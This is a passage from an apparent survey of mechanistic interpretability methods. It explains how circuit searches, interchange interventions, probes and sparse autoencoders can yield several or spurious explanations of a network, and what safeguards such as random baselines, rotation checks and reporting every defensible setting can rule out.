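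With the width fixed at three, the number of explanations fell as the researchers trained networks on more gates at once, up to four. Beyond four gates, there was no clear change. This suggests that some of the multiple explanations come from spare capacity. A network trained on only one gate can compute the same thing twice, or compute things it doesn't need.

A test on handwritten digits suggests that the problem isn't limited to logic gates. The researchers trained a larger network to distinguish 0s from 1s. It had 128 neurons in each of its first two hidden layers and three in each of the last three. They searched only the small final part and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Joining any of these to the whole earlier part gives a circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least that many. However, the part they searched was about as small as the XOR network, and they counted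 circuits without checking whether they used different algorithms.

Choosing the simplest explanation wouldn't determine which one is correct. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more neuron than a completely different one.

### What happens if any map is allowed?

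In these searches, each variable of the algorithm had its own neurons. In larger networks, a variable may instead lie along a direction that mixes many neurons. Researchers therefore apply a map φ to the activation, swap some of the new coordinates, and apply φ⁻¹ to return to the network's original coordinates. In distributed alignment search, the standard method, φ is a rotation trained to maximize the IIA.

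Nothing in the definition of causal alignment requires φ to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. The proof has five premises:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
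2. No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough, and has enough steps in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The second premise is false for the two-neuron XOR network, which is why we could reject the second formula there. Sutter and colleagues show that the premise almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

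Roughly, the theorem holds because φ can act as a lookup table. Each input has its own activation, so φ can label that activation with the values the algorithm's variables take for that input. A swap produces a new combination of labels, and φ⁻¹ can send this combination to any activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The third premise guarantees that such an activation exists. The algorithm's logic is then in the map φ, so perfect IIA is no evidence that the logic is in the network.

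To test whether such maps can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained small networks to look at two pairs of items and decide whether both pairs match or neither does. With rotations, the IIA of an algorithm that checks each pair separately fell sharply in the third layer, as if the intermediate results were no longer available there. With nonlinear maps, the IIA was almost perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights.

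They also tested Pythia language models on indirect object identification. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should predict "Juana". The candidate algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to pick a name. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. In the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA with nonlinear maps was almost perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. With rotations, the IIA rose roughly as the model's performance improved.

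These results go further than the theorem in one way, since the untrained models violate its fifth premise. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and training the maps didn't always produce one. An algorithm that simply stores the first item stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their nonlinear maps.

### Restricting the maps

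Researchers could allow only simple maps, but that choice assumes something about how the network encodes features. Allowing only rotations, for example, assumes that the encoding is linear. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is reason to think that the network encodes the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in exchange for a higher IIA.

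Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, respond to the theorem without restricting the maps. They compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that ordinary objects would count as running almost any program if the rules for matching physical states to computational ones were loose enough. They are willing to accept that a network implements any algorithm that some map aligns with it, since the map does give control over the network's output. But they argue that not every such algorithm explains the network, because a good explanation also predicts what the network will do in new situations.

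They give the example of a child who sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the pairs are either both matching or both mismatched. One explanation is that the child labels each pair "same" or "different" and then compares the labels. If so, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. Failure would count against the explanation, however well it fitted the original cases.

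One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this criterion. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained none of the names from the training sentences. But the maps worked on new examples similar to the training sentences, so a test of generalisation has to go beyond an ordinary held-out set.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later showed that linear maps can also be unreliable, because they can join two unrelated directions. Suppose a language model has one coordinate for the gender of a sentence's subject and a second that makes the verb plural when positive. The model never uses the gender coordinate to choose a verb. "The man" gives (−2, −1) and "the woman" gives (2, −1), so the model correctly chooses "is" for both.

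Now suppose we use the diagonal direction (1, 1) for an interchange intervention, with the man as the base and the woman as the source. The difference between the two activations is (4, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (2, 2). Adding this to the man's activation gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now positive, so the model chooses "are". The swap has turned a difference in gender into a change in the verb coordinate, which the model itself does not do. A researcher who looked only at such swaps could wrongly conclude that the model makes verbs plural for female subjects.

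Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can do this whenever inputs separate cleanly enough along one direction and another direction controls the output. They then found such a map for gender and verb number in Pythia-1b. Rotations alone had a weaker effect, but adding an unrestricted linear map on just two coordinates was enough. The map also worked on held-out sentences.

Researchers had taken the second example seriously, whereas nobody would propose the first as an algorithm for English. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one into the tens column. If Llama-3.1-8B does the same, replacing its "carry" variable with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The slightly more flexible maps could produce this change, but rotations couldn't.

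Further tests suggest that this wasn't the model's own carry. Within the two-dimensional plane found using the map, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular one changed the answer. Removing the plane lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The same information about carrying could also shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which doesn't happen in ordinary addition. These tests aren't conclusive, since networks can compensate for a missing part, and Sutter and colleagues have no formal definition of when two directions are causally unrelated. But they show why a high IIA should not be the only evidence for an algorithm.

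### Different circuits in language models

Researchers usually search a language model for one circuit and present it as the circuit for the task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that there will usually be others. If a network's connections make roughly additive contributions to its decision, different sets of connections can have the same total. For example, if four connections contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1, then 4 + 1 and 3 + 2 both give 5, with no connection in common. The number of possible sets grows so quickly with the size of the network that near-matches become inevitable, and a small mismatch doesn't matter if the model's answer scores far enough above the alternatives. The proof shows that different circuits exist, but not that they use different algorithms.

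*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether they do. In the main task, a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then unrelated words, then A B C, and has to predict D. The researchers built sequences from words in four frequency bands, plus a control that mixed the bands. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, 75 in total, by removing connections that hardly affected the output.

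The circuits looked different. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average only 39% of the connections found in at least one of them, and two from different bands shared 37%. A researcher with one circuit for common words and one for rare words might easily have concluded that the model copies the two kinds of word in different ways.

But the circuits were almost interchangeable. The researchers started with the connections that all five conditions shared, then added those found in only one condition. The added connections improved accuracy in the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in the condition they came from. In all models but the smallest, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Circuits from repeated searches also worked about equally well on one another's test data.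 The search seems to choose somewhat arbitrarily among many routes for the same computation.

The researchers also swapped the activation at the last position between sequences from different bands. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the prediction followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because by a late layer the activation may already contain the answer, and swapping it would then change the prediction regardless of how the model had computed that answer. More reassuringly, in a control experiment on small transformers trained to use two different rules depending on a cue, the same procedure did detect the difference. It could still miss differences between features inside a single component, or between positions in the text.

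A circuit's apparent stability also depends on the level at which researchers define it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits made of whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) in five models on six tasks. These circuits were highly consistent but weren't specific to their tasks. Removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy about as much as removing the task's own circuit, because the circuits shared most of their components. Circuits made of single neurons overlapped only when the tasks were closely related.

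Working with whole components can also hide differences between circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared keeping only the selected connections with keeping every outgoing connection of any component that had at least one selected. The second method, which is common in circuit research, raised the accuracy of the connections shared by all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points. Much of the resulting accuracy came from connections the search had not selected.

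### Interchangeable groups of neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a similar question about groups of neurons. Yavuz started from a Goodfire demonstration in which a model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" after researchers removed 18 neurons. Such a demonstration doesn't show how many of the 18 were necessary, or whether removing other neurons would have had the same effect.

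Yavuz wrote 20 questions that need two steps, such as finding a film's main character and then that character's enemy. For each question that a model answered correctly and with enough confidence, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the final one. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

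Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The whole group was rarely necessary. In the *Lion King* example, four, seven or eight neurons were enough, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, at least two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer.

Such alternatives were more common when the model's confidence was lower. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the intermediate answer. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in 4 of 13 cases with a higher margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing the results for one of the models, and so calls this comparison exploratory.

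Arithmetic may explain most of the pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons can change the answer, so the group can be split into three non-overlapping sets that each change it. If the margin is 7.5, changing the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must share at least four. Only the amount needed to change the answer differs between the two cases. The neurons' real effects were close enough to additive to make this explanation plausible. The number of alternative circuits can therefore depend on where researchers set the threshold for success, as well as on the network.

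The method of intervention can also affect whether neurons appear to be part of how a model recalls a fact. In a separate experiment on capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from questions about other countries had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

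### When are two explanations equivalent?

We have to decide when two explanations are the same before we can count them. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Méloux and colleagues found a network that fits both XOR formulas, but the formulas are not equivalent by this definition, because the two-neuron network at the start of this section implements only the first.

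The definition also has an approximate version. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of networks that implement the interpretations A₁ and A₂, and let d(F, G) be the distance between the internal values of two networks on the task's inputs. For each network in either set, find the distance to the closest network in the other set. The distance between the interpretations is the largest of these:

d(A₁, A₂) = max{ sup_F inf_G d(F, G), sup_G inf_F d(F, G) },

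where F ranges over S₁ and G over S₂. The interpretations are equivalent to within ε if this distance is less than ε.

The answer depends on the level of abstraction. If an interpretation consists of one step, "turn the input into the output", every network with the right behaviour implements it. If it specifies every internal value, only one network does. Sun and Toneva measure the level of abstraction by the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation, which they call interpretive compression. The answer also depends on which maps are allowed. If any map is allowed, every network that satisfies the premises of Sutter and colleagues' theorem implements every algorithm for its task.

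Sun and Toneva's practical test, congruity, compares two models without first working out what algorithm either one uses. It creates variants of each model by changing components that don't matter for the task, on the assumption that this leaves the algorithm intact. It then asks whether the first model's representation is at least as close to that of its own variant as to that of the second model, and does the same the other way round. The measure of closeness is how well a linear map can predict each representation from the other. If s is the number of "yes" answers over n rounds,

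congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If a model is always closer to its own variants, both answers are "yes" every time, so s/n = 2 and congruity is 0. If it is closer to them only half the time, s/n = 1 and congruity is 1.

The first test used transformers whose algorithms were known, all of which decided whether a list of ten numbers contained each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting, and each algorithm had 100 implementations. Congruity was high between implementations of the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The intermediate value makes sense because the four sorting algorithms all sort the list and then check it, but differ in their details.

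On indirect object identification, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This matches earlier studies, which had found different circuits in the two families. This result is less convincing than the first experiment, because models in a family also share training data and design, and either could make their representations similar. The test also relies on researchers to identify the components that don't matter, and Sun and Toneva acknowledge that this choice determines the level at which the test compares interpretations.

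### Redundancy, level of description or weak tests?

The copying circuits in Pythia are the best evidence of redundancy in a network. They use different connections, but each works on the others' inputs, and repeated searches keep finding new combinations. Each circuit correctly describes one sufficient route, and is wrong only if someone presents it as the only route. When small networks learn more tasks, the number of explanations falls, which also points to redundancy.

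Two explanations of the same network can both be correct if they describe it at different levels. "This network computes XOR" and "this network computes an OR and rules out an AND" can both be true, just as two sorting programs can use the same method but differ in their steps. Researchers only have to state which level they mean and use the same level when they compare networks.

The alignments with untrained models come from weak criteria, and the carry variable in Llama probably does too. Researchers can screen out many such explanations by checking whether the same method succeeds on a network with random weights, whether the explanation holds for new kinds of input, and whether the network still works without the parts the explanation refers to.

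The XOR counts are harder to classify. Some of the 45,543 readings place the same gates in different neurons, which may be redundancy. Others come from reading one neuron as OR or as AND depending on the cut, which is a weakness of the criterion. If both formulas passed a stricter test that required them to account for every internal state, the network would contain both algorithms, and both explanations would be correct. The studies of language models have found alternative parts that do the same job, but they haven't established that a network contains two different algorithms at the same level of detail.

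## When do several descriptions mislead researchers?

Several descriptions of one network can mislead researchers when they report a result as a fact about the network but it depends on the description they chose. A measurement may depend on the choice of axes, a method may find structure that training did not produce, or an analyst's settings may determine the explanation. Researchers can catch many of these mistakes by repeating the analysis after changing something that should not affect the result.

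### A count that depends on the axes

Parallel analysis is a common way to count how many directions of variation in a set of activations stand out from noise. It finds the main directions, called components, and the variance along each. It then shuffles the values of each coordinate among the inputs, separately for each coordinate, which preserves each coordinate's values but removes the correlations between coordinates. A component counts only if its variance is larger than the shuffled data would usually produce.

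Karasan showed that this count can change when the activations rotate. Suppose the activations have two coordinates but vary along only one direction, with a variance of 2. If that direction is the first axis, the coordinates have variances of 2 and 0. Shuffling only reorders the first coordinate's values, so the largest variance in the shuffled data is still 2. The real component doesn't exceed it, and the count is zero. If we rotate the activations by 45 degrees, each coordinate has a variance of 1, and the two are perfectly correlated. Shuffling breaks the correlation, and with enough inputs the largest variance in the shuffled data falls to about 1. The real component still has a variance of 2, so the count is one.

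Karasan rotated five language models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, without changing their outputs. The task was to judge whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question. Parallel analysis, which compares data with shuffled copies, selected components from the passage's activations. A score then measured how much of the answer's activations lay in the space those components spanned, and a threshold fixed before the rotation turned the score into a decision. Across 75 combinations of model, data set and rotation, a median of 26% of the decisions changed. In a control on four of the models, repeating the shuffles with another seed and no rotation changed none of 1,200 decisions.

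The full procedure also rescales each coordinate to the same variance, and this step depends on the axes too. Karasan left out the rescaling in a controlled test on the same four models, so the real components had exactly the same variances before and after rotation. The count still changed in 1,141 of 1,200 cases. In the main experiment the changes were usually small, with a median of 2 on counts of around 39, but they moved many scores across the threshold.

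Karasan proves that no shuffle or other procedure that uses only the activations can keep every coordinate's values, remove the correlations and also give matching results in every rotated basis. A rotation can turn any direction into an axis, so a procedure that kept the values along the axes in every basis would have to keep them along every direction. Those values determine the correlations, so the procedure could not remove them.

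Two other scores avoid the problem because they depend only on lengths and inner products. One keeps the fewest components that together explain 90% of the variance. The other uses all the components but gives weak ones less weight. Rotation changed both by less than one part in ten million. They ranked a passage with evidence above one without it 70% and 71% of the time, compared with 70% for parallel analysis.

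Always using the native axes instead would make the count reproducible, but two copies of the same model could get different counts because engineers already rotate models before compressing them. Comparing two models would also mix differences in what they encode with accidental differences in how training oriented their axes.

### Finding structure in random networks

A method can also return a plausible explanation of a network that has learned nothing. In their dead-salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. They trained a linear probe on each layer of BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes did much better than guessing on every layer, which researchers often take as evidence that a network has learned to represent the property. But probes also did well on 100 copies of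 BERT with random weights, and no layer of the trained network gave significantly better results than these copies. When the probes identified parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers of the trained network gave significantly better results than the random copies.

Random networks do well because they pass on much of their input. A review that contains "terrible" produces different activations from one that contains "great", even when the weights are random. BERT may still have learned a lot about sentiment, but the probe's accuracy is poor evidence of it.

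The same problem affects sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. A language model explained each sampled feature, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in a text had activated the feature. In the larger models, explanations of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell to roughly chance.

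Random layers might preserve sparse structure that an SAE can find. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz with few nonzero entries in z, then a random matrix W turns it into Wx = (WD)z, which is still a sum of a few directions, but different ones. Heap and colleagues found that random layers might even make activations look sparser, but they leave open which effect explains their results.

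The features themselves differed. Those in random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to explain, so it gets a high score. The score therefore doesn't reflect the difference that researchers care about most. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained networks.

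Méloux and colleagues propose making such comparisons a routine statistical test. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on B randomised ones, then calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or just under 0.05, so the test need not take much compute. But the choice of what to randomise matters. In another experiment, they predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Randomising the later layers but keeping the embeddings reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings. Comparing the trained network with this partly randomised one shows that the later layers contributed only a small part of the result,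 whereas comparing it only with guessing would make the whole result look like a map that the network computed.

### Can an intervention create what it seems to find?

Random baselines are less useful for interventions on a trained network, because the network does have a mechanism and researchers need to know whether the intervention used it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that an intervention along a learned direction can produce the right answer through a pathway the network does not normally use.

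Their simplest example is a network with three hidden neurons that copies its input x to its output. The neurons' activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first neuron follows the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, but would affect the output if it weren't. Only the third does the copying. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, which give activations (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). If we replace only the base's component along the diagonal between the first two neurons with the source's, the activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2×2 + 1 = 5. Replacing the third neuron's activation with its source value would give the same output, but this swap left the third neuron unchanged.

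Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. They trained one direction in the hidden neurons of one MLP, and another in the residual stream, to carry the order of the two names. They tested each direction by removing the part that the next weights ignore. The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed on average. A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

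| What the researchers swapped | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without the ignored part | 14% | 128% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that cannot influence the output by itself, so Makelov and colleagues call that direction an illusion. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all its effect, and they accept it as genuine.

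In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label, arguing that the test would also apply it to the third neuron in the small network. They split that neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remainder gave 1.8 instead of 5. But this result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as a swap along a direction requires, the output is 5 again. The misleading diagonal then passes too, because a network with a single output responds to only one direction. So we can't use the small network to judge whether the test works.

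The two groups also disagree about which directions count as genuine. In the small network, rotating the hidden layer gives the diagonal direction the role of the third neuron, so it is arbitrary to call one real and the other an illusion. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that in a transformer the same rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which the architecture keeps separate. Wu and colleagues regard such directions as simply facts about distributed representations.

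Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own, since several components may produce the answer together. That is reasonable, but it doesn't justify their second experiment, on factual recall, in which they trained each direction on one pair of facts and didn't test it on others.

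Later work supports parts of both positions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, which is sometimes harmless but sometimes activates hidden pathways. To find out when this matters, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) added pathways to four language models and checked that these pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt. It then used distributed alignment search to train directions along which to swap activations. On a task about gendered pronouns, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps got most of their effect from the added pathways, as long as the swaps pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. Optimisation will therefore use such a pathway if it can reach one.

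Unmodified models gave less cause for concern. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful swaps depended on neurons leaving their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% for one task, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Their check also often missed planted pathways when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

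Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest comparing a learned direction with a swap of the whole activation, which involves no training. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the small network, the third neuron contributes 4, the diagonal contributes 4, and the one remaining direction contributes −4, for a total of 4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have an opposite effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction learned just before the output moved the model's verdict on film reviews three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, most such excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the network's own effect instead of rewarding larger effects.

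By this standard, both GPT-2 directions in the table are inflated, including the one that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. The diagonal in the small network isn't inflated. The comparison can show that training has exaggerated an effect, but not whether the direction is part of the network's own mechanism.

### Would two auditors find the same circuit?

Even without a faulty measure or a misleading direction, two competent analysts can reach different conclusions. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often this happens when they study the same network with the same software. The network was GPT-2 Small and the task again indirect object identification. Mahale varied seven choices:

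- the objective used to find important connections
- the way of neutralising the other connections
- the altered prompts that supply replacement activations
- the measure of the circuit's performance
- the threshold that determines its size
- the wording of the prompts
- the seed, which here selects the prompts

Of 15,840 combinations of settings, each setting taken from a published implementation, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour takes place and how widely it is spread. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of analyses, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, placed it in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the connections found in either.

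Agreeing on one setting would not solve the problem. Fixing the performance measure, the most influential choice, lowered the disagreement only to 59%. Some of the remaining disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statement, 27% of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits of matching size disagreed 38% of the time, so the real circuits carried information about the network.

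The circuits could still have carried out the same computation in different ways, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found in Pythia, so Mahale checked whether they succeeded on the same examples. Two circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but their accuracy alone would produce almost as much agreement by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means chance-level agreement). Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

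That conclusion holds for whether these circuits can replace one another, but it is weak evidence that the network uses several algorithms. A third of the circuits had only ten connections. The smallest circuits were right about half the time, which is close to guessing, so we would expect them to disagree. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time, so their kappa depends on whether their rare errors coincide. Each setting was defensible by itself, but a careful analyst might have rejected many of the combinations.

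The result matters more for audits. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", and a provider might submit a circuit as evidence. But one provider could honestly report "early layers" and another "late layers" for the same model, and a less honest one could choose the settings that gave the more convenient answer. An auditor who reran the analysis with the same settings would confirm either answer.

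Mahale proposes that providers declare the range of defensible settings in advance and report how many of the resulting analyses support their statement. The evidence would be acceptable only if the most common statement reached a set share of the analyses, such as 80%. In the study, it reached 41%. The study covers one old model and one task, so this figure may not apply elsewhere, though the procedure would. The auditor would not have to decide which settings are correct, but the provider could narrow the declared range to get agreement.

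### What the safeguards can rule out

| Safeguard | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotate the model without changing its outputs and measure again | A result that comes from the choice of axes | A stable measurement of something the network doesn't use |
| Repeat the analysis on randomised networks | A score that comes from the input or the method | A wrong explanation of something the network did learn |
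| Report all explanations that pass, under all defensible settings | A conclusion that only one set of choices supports | A mistake that all the settings share |
| Test the explanation on new kinds of input | An explanation that only fits the original examples | A rival that makes the same predictions there |

An invariance check has to use transformations that should not affect whether the claim is true. A count of components in the residual stream should stay the same under any rotation that the architecture allows. But a claim about one MLP neuron need not hold after a rotation of the MLP's neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so failing that check would not be evidence against the claim.

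Reporting a set of explanations is more useful if researchers also try to shrink the set. In an example from Méloux and colleagues, neurons A and B each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the network outputs A OR B. Either neuron is enough if we remove the other, so two circuits of the same size pass, and we can't use simplicity to choose between them. But if we set A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the explanation that includes both neurons. More tests can never enlarge the set of explanations that pass perfectly, but they may still leave more than one. Méloux and colleagues still had many explanations left for XOR after interchange interventions.

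Testing an explanation on new inputs helps most when they differ from the old ones in a way the explanation should handle. The unfamiliar names used to test the nonlinear maps of Sutter and colleagues differed in this way. Liu and Chen evaluated their swaps on prompt pairs held out from training, but most of the successes on the pronoun task still came from the planted pathways. A researcher relying only on an ordinary held-out test would have taken those successes as confirmation of the explanation.

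## When do several descriptions lead to new hypotheses?

Several descriptions of a network lead to new hypotheses when a pattern that is complicated in one description is simple in another, or when two descriptions give conflicting accounts of how the network works and someone finds a way to test them. Both have happened with small networks trained on tasks with known rules. It is much less clear that researchers should generally keep several descriptions, because the evidence is mostly a few successful cases.

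### Productive ambiguity in mathematics and physics

Grosholz set out the idea of productive ambiguity in *Representation and Productive Ambiguity in Mathematics and the Sciences* (2007). Jesseph explains in a review of the book that an ambiguity is productive only when its readings come from very different styles of representation and connecting them suggests new ways to understand the objects under study.

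The equation in her example stands for both a set of numbers and a curve, and in the passage that Oliveri quotes, it also stands for all the polynomials that are zero everywhere on that curve. She calls this ambiguity "controlled and precise" and thinks it lets mathematicians apply number theory and geometry to the same problem.

A standard exercise shows how this can work. Suppose we want fractions x and y that satisfy x² + y² = 1. If we think only of numbers, we might search by trial and error. But the equation also describes a circle, so we can draw a line with slope t through the point (−1, 0) on it. The line meets the circle at one other point, ((1 − t²)/(1 + t²), 2t/(1 + t²)), and both coordinates are fractions whenever t is. For example, a slope of 2/3 gives (5/13, 12/13), so 5² + 12² = 13². We can find every solution except (−1, 0) this way.

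Oliveri objects that Grosholz never explains why ambiguity should help to solve problems. Oliveri proposes instead that two theories of the same object capture different aspects of it. Those aspects are probably related, so what we learn from one theory can answer a question in the other. If Oliveri is right, using two descriptions of a network together should help only if both are true of it.

Jesseph finds the case studies persuasive but doubts that they all involve the same kind of reasoning. Jesseph also points out that ambiguity has led mathematicians astray. Leonhard Euler assigned sums to infinite series that don't settle on any value, and the same series could get very different sums. For example, 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … seems to equal 0 if grouped as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + …, but 1 if grouped as 1 − (1 − 1) − (1 − 1) − …. To guard against this, Jesseph uses an old distinction between discovery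 and justification. Ambiguity may be welcome while mathematicians look for a result, but the proof must be rigorous.

In his 1965 Nobel lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman said that theories that make the same predictions are "not psychologically identical", because they suggest different changes to someone looking for a better theory. He had an unusual formulation of electrodynamics in which the agreement with relativity was easy to see, so he could modify the theory without losing that agreement. When Hans Bethe explained that such a modification would help remove an infinity from the calculations, Feynman offered to bring him one the next day.

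Feynman had doubts about the method too. Most of the ideas he developed along the way do not appear in the final theory, and he never found the infinity-free theory he had originally wanted. He thought physicists as a group should know many formulations, but warned that someone who takes up an unfashionable one will most likely get nothing from it.

Grosholz's cases come from mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, so applying her term to trained networks extends it. People designed algebraic notation, and mathematicians know exactly how the different readings of an equation are related. But researchers who read one activation in two ways usually have to find out how the readings are related and whether one of them is wrong.

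### One board, described by colour or by player

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs. A player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the enclosed discs to their own colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on move lists from 20 million games of random legal moves. The model was never given the board, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

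To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time in every layer, not much better than the 27–29% for a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer of ReLUs was wrong only 1.7% of the time in the best layer. The network therefore seemed to encode the board nonlinearly. When they changed the activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a different board, the network's predictions changed to match the new board.

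In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes how a second reading of one neuron emerged. The neuron seemed to respond to a white disc on square D1 and a black disc on E2, but only on odd-numbered moves. On even-numbered moves it responded to the opposite colours. A single rule covers both cases: the neuron responds when D1 holds the opponent's disc and E2 holds the current player's.

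The two readings are related by whose turn it is. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. Then m = ct is 1 if the disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent.

| Disc | Turn | c | t | m = ct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 (mine) |
| Black | White | 1 | −1 | −1 (yours) |
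| White | Black | −1 | 1 | −1 (yours) |
| White | White | −1 | −1 | 1 (mine) |

Now suppose the network encodes m and t along two directions. A linear probe for colour has to work from a weighted sum of m and t. For black discs, the pair (m, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), which averages (0, 0). For white discs it is (−1, 1) or (1, −1), which also averages (0, 0). Any weighted sum therefore has the same average for both colours, so no threshold can separate them. This is the XOR problem again. A nonlinear probe needs only two ReLUs:

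c = ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1.

Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probe had learned something like this. The linear probe's poor score also makes sense. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised all the empty squares and guessed the colour of the others would be correct about 76% of the time.

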